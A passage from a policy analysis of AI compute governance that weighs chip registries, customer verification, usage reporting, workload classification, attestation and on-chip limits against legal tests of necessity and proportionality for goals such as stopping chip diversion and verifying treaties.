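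A chip-enforced limit also stops the work before the owner can object, whereas the hotel owners in *Patel* won a review before any punishment. A technical fault would stop the work too. In Petrie's design, a power cut resets every allowance to zero, so the firm in the earlier rental example would need 40 million new licences, one for each of the 10,000 blocks on its 4,000 chips. Computers can sign that many quickly, but the chips would stand idle if the authoriser were unreachable. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, which would help with a lost connection but not with a power cut.

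In practice, the limit might still disclose information, because every licence request reveals that a chip is in use and roughly how fast it is working. According to the 2024 memo, FlexHEG would remove the need for chip registries, location checks and human inspections. A year later, Petrie and colleagues concluded that early versions would probably need occasional inspections, and that inspectors would need a registry of owners and locations. The limit therefore has a privacy advantage over attestation only if the device is nearly flawless, and its designers do not expect such a device soon.

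A baseline ruleset, which Petrie and colleagues compare to a "bill of rights", could soften the restraint. It would let an unlicensed chip run in a small cluster or do work that the authorities had permanently approved, such as serving a particular model with its safeguards in place. If the authorities approved the most popular models, most chips that serve them would never need a licence. This would burden ordinary users far less than a cut to 1% of normal speed. However, officials could not reliably correct a baseline rule later, even if an approved model turned out to be dangerous.

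### Nvidia, China and the kill switch

In the summer of 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export limits. The regulator claimed that American AI experts had revealed location tracking in Nvidia's chips and a way to "remotely shut down the technology" (quoted in Schneier, 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*).

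Nvidia denied the backdoor allegations in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which it published in English and Chinese, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) identifies the writer as David Reber Jr., the company's chief security officer. The reply was also aimed at American politicians who wanted such controls. It compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake. Nvidia had no objection to monitoring software that customers choose to use.

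Part of this argument is about secrecy, and that part is weak against a licensing scheme that a law describes openly and outside experts can inspect. Nvidia also objects that a central control creates a single point of failure, and this applies to an open scheme too.

CNAS had defended hardware mechanisms in December 2024, before the dispute. It argued that good designs need neither secret monitoring nor back doors, citing the Secure Enclave, an Apple security module that blocks unauthorised software and helps deter theft. It also noted that some chipmakers already sell licences that let them switch off certain features remotely. But the Secure Enclave mainly protects a device's owner, while a compute limit restricts the owner. CNAS also warned that existing commercial mechanisms are not generally built to withstand a well-funded attacker who holds the chip, and that rushing new ones into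 use could force a choice between security and usability.

Nvidia later made its Fleet Intelligence monitoring software, previously optional, compulsory for some customers, but the software is not a kill switch. In Congress, Huizenga's text for the Chip Security Act also concentrates on verification. Beijing is still not satisfied, and *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports its reaction to the plan to add that bill and two other chip measures to the annual defence bill.

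Another American bill would rely on AI developers to limit their own models. James (2026), in *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*, reports that it would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down models that cost at least $100 million to train, with fines of up to $20 million a day. Such an order would affect one developer's model but not other users' chips, and the company could challenge it in court. The case for putting the limit in the chip is that an order would not stop a developer willing to defy the government.

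### Who holds the keys

The most important single point of failure is the secret key that signs the licences. Even 10,000 security blocks on a chip would not protect against someone who stole this key, because every block would accept licences forged with it. If someone destroyed every copy of the key, all the chips would use up their allowances and stop working permanently. Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places, using different keys for different batches of chips, and requiring several parties to sign each licence.

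Requiring several signatures also determines who can abuse the system. Suppose five governments each hold a key.

| Signatures required | Governments needed to issue a licence | Refusals needed to block one |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 1 | 5 |
| A majority | 3 | 3 |
| All five | 5 | 1 |

If one signature is enough, any of the five governments can license its own forbidden training run. If all five must sign, any one of them can shut down the others' chips by not signing. A majority rule avoids both problems, but three allied governments could still shut down the other two's chips. Ansari found no detailed design for sharing this authority and expects many countries that import chips to reject a scheme that lets a foreign power disable those chips.

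A key-holder could also refuse a licence for reasons unrelated to AI safety, such as a trade dispute. FlexHEG could give its controllers even more power, because its rules are in firmware that they can update. In one version, the chip stops unless its owner installs an update every three months or so, so the owner cannot decline a new rule. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that whoever sets the rules could easily gain great power over how people use the chips. The original plan was for permanent rules to restrict what later updates could do, but they doubt early versions could achieve this.

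Attestation has a weaker form of the same problem, since an update could make a chip report more than it did before. *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) proposes limiting the firmware to collecting a few critical pieces of information, such as whether training has passed a compute threshold or snapshots of the model's weights. Snapshots are much more intrusive than a yes-or-no answer about the threshold, because they could expose the developer's most valuable secret.

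### Grades for attestation and blocking

These intrusiveness grades, where low means mild, assume that attestation reports only whether a model has passed a compute limit.

| Intrusiveness | Attestation | Blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of information | Low | Low |
| Identification | Medium | Medium with licences, low without |
| Uninvolved users | High, or medium if small clusters are exempt | High, or medium if small clusters are exempt |
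| Continuity | Medium | Medium with licences, low without |
| Restraint | Low | High |
| Other uses | Medium, or high if updates can add questions | High |

Blocking without licences means a fixed limit inside the chip that needs no outside approval, so officials need not know who owns the chip.

Risk reduction here means holding training to an agreed limit, and high risk-reduction grades are better. There are no trials to draw on, so all grades except those for coverage and readiness describe how the hardware should perform if it works as designed.

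| Risk reduction | Attestation | Blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Low now | Low now |
| Detection rate | High | High |
| Few false alarms | High | Low for simple allowances, medium if the chip follows single runs |
| Resistance to evasion | Medium against companies, low against states | Medium against companies, low against states |
| Readiness | Medium for single chips, low for large clusters | Low |
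| Gain over existing measures | High | High if a report would come too late, otherwise no more than attestation |

Attestation is closer to practical use because Nvidia's H100 can already sign reports about its own state. Ansari says this does not yet extend to work spread across many chips, which is how developers train large models. Blocking gets lower grades on false alarms because a lost connection or a delayed licence can stop lawful work even when the count is correct.

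The low grade against states reflects their access to specialist laboratories and possibly to chip factories. Ansari considers it implausible that even a government could alter thousands of chips one by one, and worries more about a hidden flaw added during design or manufacture, since every chip in the production run would have it. Inspectors could take apart a random sample of chips to look for such flaws and check sealed enclosures for signs of tampering.

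## The least restrictive adequate measure for each goal

The least restrictive adequate measure differs by goal, because a measure that is adequate for one goal can be useless for another. The table marks each measure's adequacy as of December 2026. "With another" means the measure is adequate only alongside a second one, which can be a tool outside the five, such as physical inspection. Signed replies about a chip's location count as part of the registry, and other attestation counts as on-chip enforcement. The marks are judgments, and a government with a stricter standard of adequacy could reasonably lower several of them.

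| Goal | Chip registry | Customer verification | Usage reporting | Workload classification | On-chip enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop diversion | With another | Inadequate | Inadequate | Inadequate | Inadequate |
| Know how much compute exists and who holds it | Alone | Inadequate | With another | Inadequate | Inadequate |
| Keep barred customers off rented compute | Inadequate | Alone for large rentals, inadequate for small ones | Inadequate | Inadequate | Inadequate |
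| Find undeclared training runs | With another | With another | With another | With another | Inadequate |
| Hold states to an agreed limit | With another, if the limit is high | Inadequate | Inadequate | Inadequate | Inadequate |

The last column is the same in every row because neither blocking nor attestation is ready for large clusters. Even if both worked, blocking would rarely pass a necessity test, because milder measures already serve most of the other goals.

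### Diverted chips

Suppose a measure against diversion is adequate if it exposes most diversions of a thousand or more chips within a few months. A registry without location checks falls short because it relies on the people breaking the rules to report that the chips have moved. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found that restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China through university purchases and re-export from Southeast Asia almost four years after the controls began.

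Location checks make the record much more useful and are fairly mild, but a missing or slow reply only gives officials a reason to look further. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, judged the available methods on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. It favours a central system of delay-based checks, with physical inspections to investigate leads. It predicts that such a system would raise smugglers' costs but warns that it has significant shortcomings that have received too little attention. Because location checks alone are not enough, the mildest adequate measure is a registry with location checks and inspections of suspicious cases.

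A video tour of the data centre would intrude less than a visit, but IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* warns that an owner could stage the tour or fake the footage with AI. IAPS considers visits effective but labour-intensive, and would keep them for high-risk exports.

Not every owner needs the same checks. Huizenga's text for the Chip Security Act would let the Commerce Department accept a trusted company's assurances instead. If such a company is very unlikely to divert its chips, a necessity test favours accepting its assurances and reserving delay checks for riskier owners. Public cost is unlikely to rule out any of these options. The Congressional Budget Office (2026) estimated that the government would spend about $12 million under the bill over its first few years.

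### How much compute exists

For planning, a government might be satisfied with a total accurate to within 10% and a list of the largest holders. Public estimates of chip sales are much less accurate. A sector total is the least restrictive option, but it doesn't show who holds the compute. Provider totals identify the holders, but they count only hours used on rented chips, so they leave out idle chips and companies' own data centres.

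A yearly count of the chips each company holds, by type, would fill both gaps. Only companies above a certain size would need to report, since five American companies own most of the world's AI compute. Officials could compare the counts with chipmakers' sales figures. Together, provider totals and yearly counts are probably the least restrictive adequate measure.

A full registry would also be adequate if owners had to declare the chips they already have. But it would collect each chip's identifier and the details of every small owner, which planning does not require. A government that already kept a registry to combat smuggling could add up the entries without imposing new paperwork, though it would be using the records for a second purpose.

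### Barred customers

A barred company should not be able to rent enough compute to train a leading model unless it deceives a provider that has properly investigated it. The least restrictive measure that achieves this is an identity check above a compute floor. Voluntary reporting by providers, the next milder option, is inadequate because a provider that has never verified a customer may not know that the customer is barred. A usage flag is also inadequate because it shows how much compute an account has used but not who really owns the account.

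Lu recommends limiting both the information officials can request and the companies a rule covers. A compute floor limits which companies are covered, and it should be as high as possible while still covering the rentals the government fears. If the government fears a training run of 10²⁵ operations, it has little reason to investigate a customer who can afford only a thousandth of that.

A floor does not stop hackers, who may need only one cheap server. Checking every account would reach them, but many would get through with stolen identities or shell companies. No design is adequate for this part of the goal, so the necessity test does not support the broadest and most intrusive version of customer verification. After an attack, police could request a particular account's records. That would help them find the attacker, which is a different goal from keeping the attacker out.

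### Undeclared training runs

Finding most of the undeclared runs above the legal threshold within a few months is enough for this goal. The least restrictive measure is to flag heavy users, and the next is to question the flagged customers. An honest developer that overlooked the rule will admit to training a model, but one hiding a run will claim to be serving a chatbot.

Providers can test that claim by classifying the workload, and they need to do so only for flagged clusters. They also need verified identities to recognise a developer that has split its run among several providers. The least restrictive adequate measure for rented chips is therefore to flag clusters, then question the customer, then classify the workload.

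This does not work for companies that run their own chips, so a regulator would have to rely on audited declarations for them. Ansari rates physical inspection of data centres as usable now, and concludes that domestic regulation in general can work with tools that already exist or nearly do.

### Strict and moderate necessity applied to one goal

The choice between classifying only flagged clusters and classifying every job can depend on how necessity is interpreted. Suppose developers carry out 20 undeclared runs among 100,000 jobs in a year. Classifying every job would detect 19 of them. Classifying only flagged clusters would detect 17, because two more developers keep their clusters just below the flagging threshold.

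On the strict reading, the milder system does not count as an alternative, because it finds 17 of the 20 runs and monitoring everyone finds 19. Monitoring everyone therefore passes the necessity stage, and a court considers the burden on uninvolved customers only at the balancing stage. On the moderate reading, the court asks whether finding 17 runs achieves the goal in a real and substantial way. If the legislature had said that finding three-quarters of the runs would be enough, monitoring everyone would be unnecessary.

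The result also depends on how the court measures effectiveness. At the false-alarm rate in Rahman and Tajdari's tests, classifying every job would produce about 3,060 false alarms. If investigators could follow up only 500 alarms a year, chosen at random, they would confirm about three of the 19 detected runs. The milder system might produce 30 false alarms, so the same investigators could check every alarm and confirm all 17 detected runs. If effectiveness means confirmed runs, the milder system is more effective, and classifying every job fails even the strict test.

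### Limits between states

Verification is harder when the possible cheat is a government. Ansari matches 20 hardware-related mechanisms to four settings.

| Setting | Best-matched mechanisms | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| One country regulating its own companies | Billing records, customer verification, workload classification, attestation, licensing | Mostly usable now or soon |
| Agreement between two states | Location tracking, remote attestation, export controls, controls on chipmaking equipment | Partly in operation |
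| Treaty with a verification body | On-chip metering, proofs of training, sealed guarantee processors, off-switches, inspection, supply-chain controls | Mostly still in research |
| Industry self-regulation | Billing records, attestation, provider access controls, internal licensing | Few options, all voluntary |

A proof of training is a set of records that lets an inspector repeat parts of a training run and check that the developer described it truthfully. Treaties depend most on the mechanisms that are least ready for use, but inspection is an important exception.

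*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that giving inspectors more access can often make up for immature technology. Inspectors could start visiting declared data centres immediately, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave.

Verifying what the chips are doing is harder. Scher and Thiergart describe a form of accounting in which each data centre keeps a log of its chips' work and inspectors re-run a sample to check it. If the verified work accounts for nearly all the available chip-hours, too few remain for a forbidden run. But inspectors must re-run the sample in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak secrets, which would be difficult to arrange.

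Inspectors could instead limit the connections between groups of chips. In one example, 128 chips have fast connections to each other but only a slow connection to the outside. They can send out a chatbot's answers but cannot exchange the large volumes of data that training across many groups normally needs. Inspectors would need access to the building but not to anyone's code. The limit would also prevent lawful large training runs on those chips, so it is closer to enforcement than to observation. Ansari is more doubtful about such limits because newer training methods need far less communication between chips.

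### Declared and hidden data centres

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for verifying or enforcing international AI agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors and four include kill switches. They expect inspectors, cameras, measurements and re-run work to be enough together at declared sites. If doubts remained, inspectors could have the power cut off. But the study assesses only technical feasibility, not legal costs or sovereignty, so it does not show that such a system would be the least restrictive.

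Hidden sites are a greater problem. A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks too large for the building. At 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or supermarket. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find sites above about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is deliberately hiding them, but may miss smaller ones.

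Whether this matters depends on the limit. At the speed assumed in the earlier examples, a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s would take:

- about 3 days for a run of 10²⁴ operations
- 29 days for 10²⁵
- almost 8 years for 10²⁷.

Four of the eight proposals cap training runs, one at 10²⁴ operations, one at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷. A cluster too small for satellites to find could easily break either of the lower caps, but not the 10²⁷ cap. A larger cluster might break even that cap if it were concealed. Koopmanschap and Barten think hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult but cannot rule it out, and a cluster of that size could perform 10²⁷ operations in about nine and a half months.

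A registry with intensive inspections could therefore be adequate for a high limit, if states accepted shutdowns when inspectors could not resolve a doubt. No mature measure is adequate for a low limit. Chips that enforce a limit would not solve this either, because a state could hide older chips that lack the mechanism.

### Inspectors or enforcing chips

Inspection is milder than blocking on some criteria and harsher on others. Inspectors enter a state's most sensitive data centres and may learn things unrelated to the treaty. A chip that silently blocks use beyond a limit discloses less but restrains its user more.

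Early enforcing chips would still need some inspections, so in practice states would be choosing between intensive inspections and occasional inspections with an automatic stop.

Inspection is probably less restrictive than licence checks for most states. An inspector's mistake leads to a diplomatic dispute, whereas a faulty licence check can shut down a hospital's computers. States also keep more control under inspection. Ansari notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, works with the consent of member states and cannot disable their facilities remotely. A state can still expel inspectors, and doing so would warn other states that something may be wrong.

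A state that fears espionage most might prefer the chips. Attestation limited to one question would suit that state better than either option, once the technology works on large clusters.

### When records can be linked

Several of these answers combine measures. A combination can be more intrusive than its parts if officials can link the records.

Suppose a country has 1,000 large cloud customers, spread evenly over 40 data centres. A usage flag under a code name could refer to any of the 1,000. If a registry shows which building the flagged chips are in, only 25 customers remain. If only one of those 25 told its provider that it planned to train a language model, the three records together identify that company and show roughly when it began training, which none of them would show alone.

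American proposals differ on who would hold such records. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the Chip Security Act, says companies would keep the location data and notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. But Huizenga's text would let the Commerce Department itself hold the record of locations and end-users, so officials could have data linking the two before they suspected anyone.

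People would also find new uses for such a record. Rehman wants Congress to make it compulsory, partly because it could help to verify a future treaty. IAPS suggests that regulators could use location information to lock or slow chips in forbidden places, once the hardware allowed it. Each use might be justified, but a court that approved a register of exports would not have considered either.

Keeping the records apart would reduce the risk. CSET recommends that a certified third party run the servers for location checks. Cloud providers could keep the customers' identities, and a statistics office could hold the usage totals. An official who wanted to combine the records would need independent approval, much as the EU's top court required in the French copyright case.

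Several mild measures can intrude less than one strong measure if barriers keep officials from searching all the records together. Without those barriers, the combined records might reveal as much about a company's plans as workload classification would. The combination would still be milder than blocking in one respect, because it would not stop any machines.

### Burdens on different people

One objection to any ranking is that the burdens fall on different people. A registry burdens chip owners, an identity check reduces the privacy of a company's directors, and a blocked chip interrupts its users' work. There is no obvious way to decide whether a director's loss of privacy is worse than a researcher's lost week of work.

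The objection does not apply when two measures burden the same people, because the regulator only has to ask which one burdens them more. Flags and classification both burden large cloud customers, and attestation and blocking both burden users of the same chips.

But the objection is serious when a regulator compares delay checks on every chip with visits to a few sites, or light checks on every cloud customer with thorough checks on a few. Courts make such comparisons too. In *Beit Sourik*, the judges had no common unit for the two losses, but they explained why the loss of security was slight and the loss of farmland severe.

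Human rights law offers a partial guide because it protects individuals more strongly than companies in many situations. A dissident who must reveal their name to rent a server has a stronger claim than a large developer that must report its chip-hours. This supports exempting small users even if the rules for large companies become stricter. Human rights law is less helpful when both burdens fall on companies. In that case, a government can only state its choice openly and give reasons.

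### Duties on developers

Milder measures outside compute oversight might make all five measures unnecessary. Governments can require developers to register, test their models and report incidents, and can protect employees who report violations. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective, and note that both can be used to verify many claims about models and chip production.

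Duties on developers do nothing about smugglers, who are usually not developers, or about a barred company that hides its identity from a cloud provider. They are also weak at enforcing agreements between states, because the government itself may be cheating, though informants can still help.

Developer registration and employee reporting work best against undeclared training. Few companies can afford a very large run, and regulators already know most of them. If registered developers reliably declared their runs and employees reported any developer that did not, classification might catch almost nothing more. Usage flags would still help find a developer that nobody had heard of.

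If the real concern is dangerous models, duties on developers may also work better than any compute oversight measure. Ansari describes how a developer could get around a training-compute threshold by training a large model that it never releases and using it to teach a smaller one below the threshold. Tests of the finished model could catch dangerous abilities however the developer produced them.

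However, measures that don't target compute can be more intrusive than those that do. The Commerce Department's planned questionnaire for developers was more intrusive than a usage total, and independent monitors inside AI companies would see even more. But these measures would affect far fewer people than a registry would, so neither approach is less intrusive in every respect.

A court would therefore have to examine this alternative separately for each goal. The alternative would be most likely to make classification unnecessary when the goal concerns undeclared domestic training, and very unlikely to replace location checks when the goal concerns diversion.

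### Which rankings survive a change in the weights

Some measures keep the same order whatever importance a regulator gives to each of the six intrusiveness criteria. From mildest to most intrusive, they are:

1. a sector total
2. a provider total
3. flags for customers above a high threshold
4. sampled classification on large clusters, with the provider keeping the readings
5. continuous classification of every customer's work.

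Each measure is at least as intrusive as the one before it on all six criteria, so no change in the weights can reverse the order. Flags should therefore come before classification, and classification of flagged clusters before classification of everyone.

Three other rankings are equally secure. A registry without location checks is less restrictive than one with them. Attestation limited to one question is less restrictive than blocking with licences. Identity checks above a compute floor are more restrictive than sampled classification on large clusters, mainly because they name individuals and can lead a provider to refuse a customer. This last ranking has little practical effect because classification cannot keep out a barred company.

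Other rankings depend on the weights.

| Choice | Probably milder | What would reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly counts with provider totals, or a full registry | Counts and totals | Giving frequency of reporting more weight than the number of owners affected |
| Identity checks above a floor, or on everyone | Checks above a floor | Giving the depth of each check more weight than the number of people affected |
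| Intensive inspections, or blocking | Inspections | Giving secrecy more weight than freedom to keep working |

The choice between counts and a registry is very close. If low, medium and high score 1, 2 and 3, each option gets 10 points. The argument for counts and totals is that a few company figures reveal little, and many small owners are unaffected.

The ranking of identity checks is even more sensitive to the scoring. With the same scores, checks on everyone total 12 points and checks above a floor total 13, so checking everyone looks milder. If "high" scores 5 instead of 3, the totals become 16 and 15, and the order reverses.

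The points don't show the difference in scale. In the earlier example, the 2024 proposal would have required a provider to verify 400,000 accounts, compared with 50 above the floor. If burdens on different customers could be added up, the two designs would be equally burdensome only if a thorough check were 8,000 times as burdensome as a light one. Someone who rejects adding burdens this way can still prefer the floor, because large companies can bear the burden more easily.
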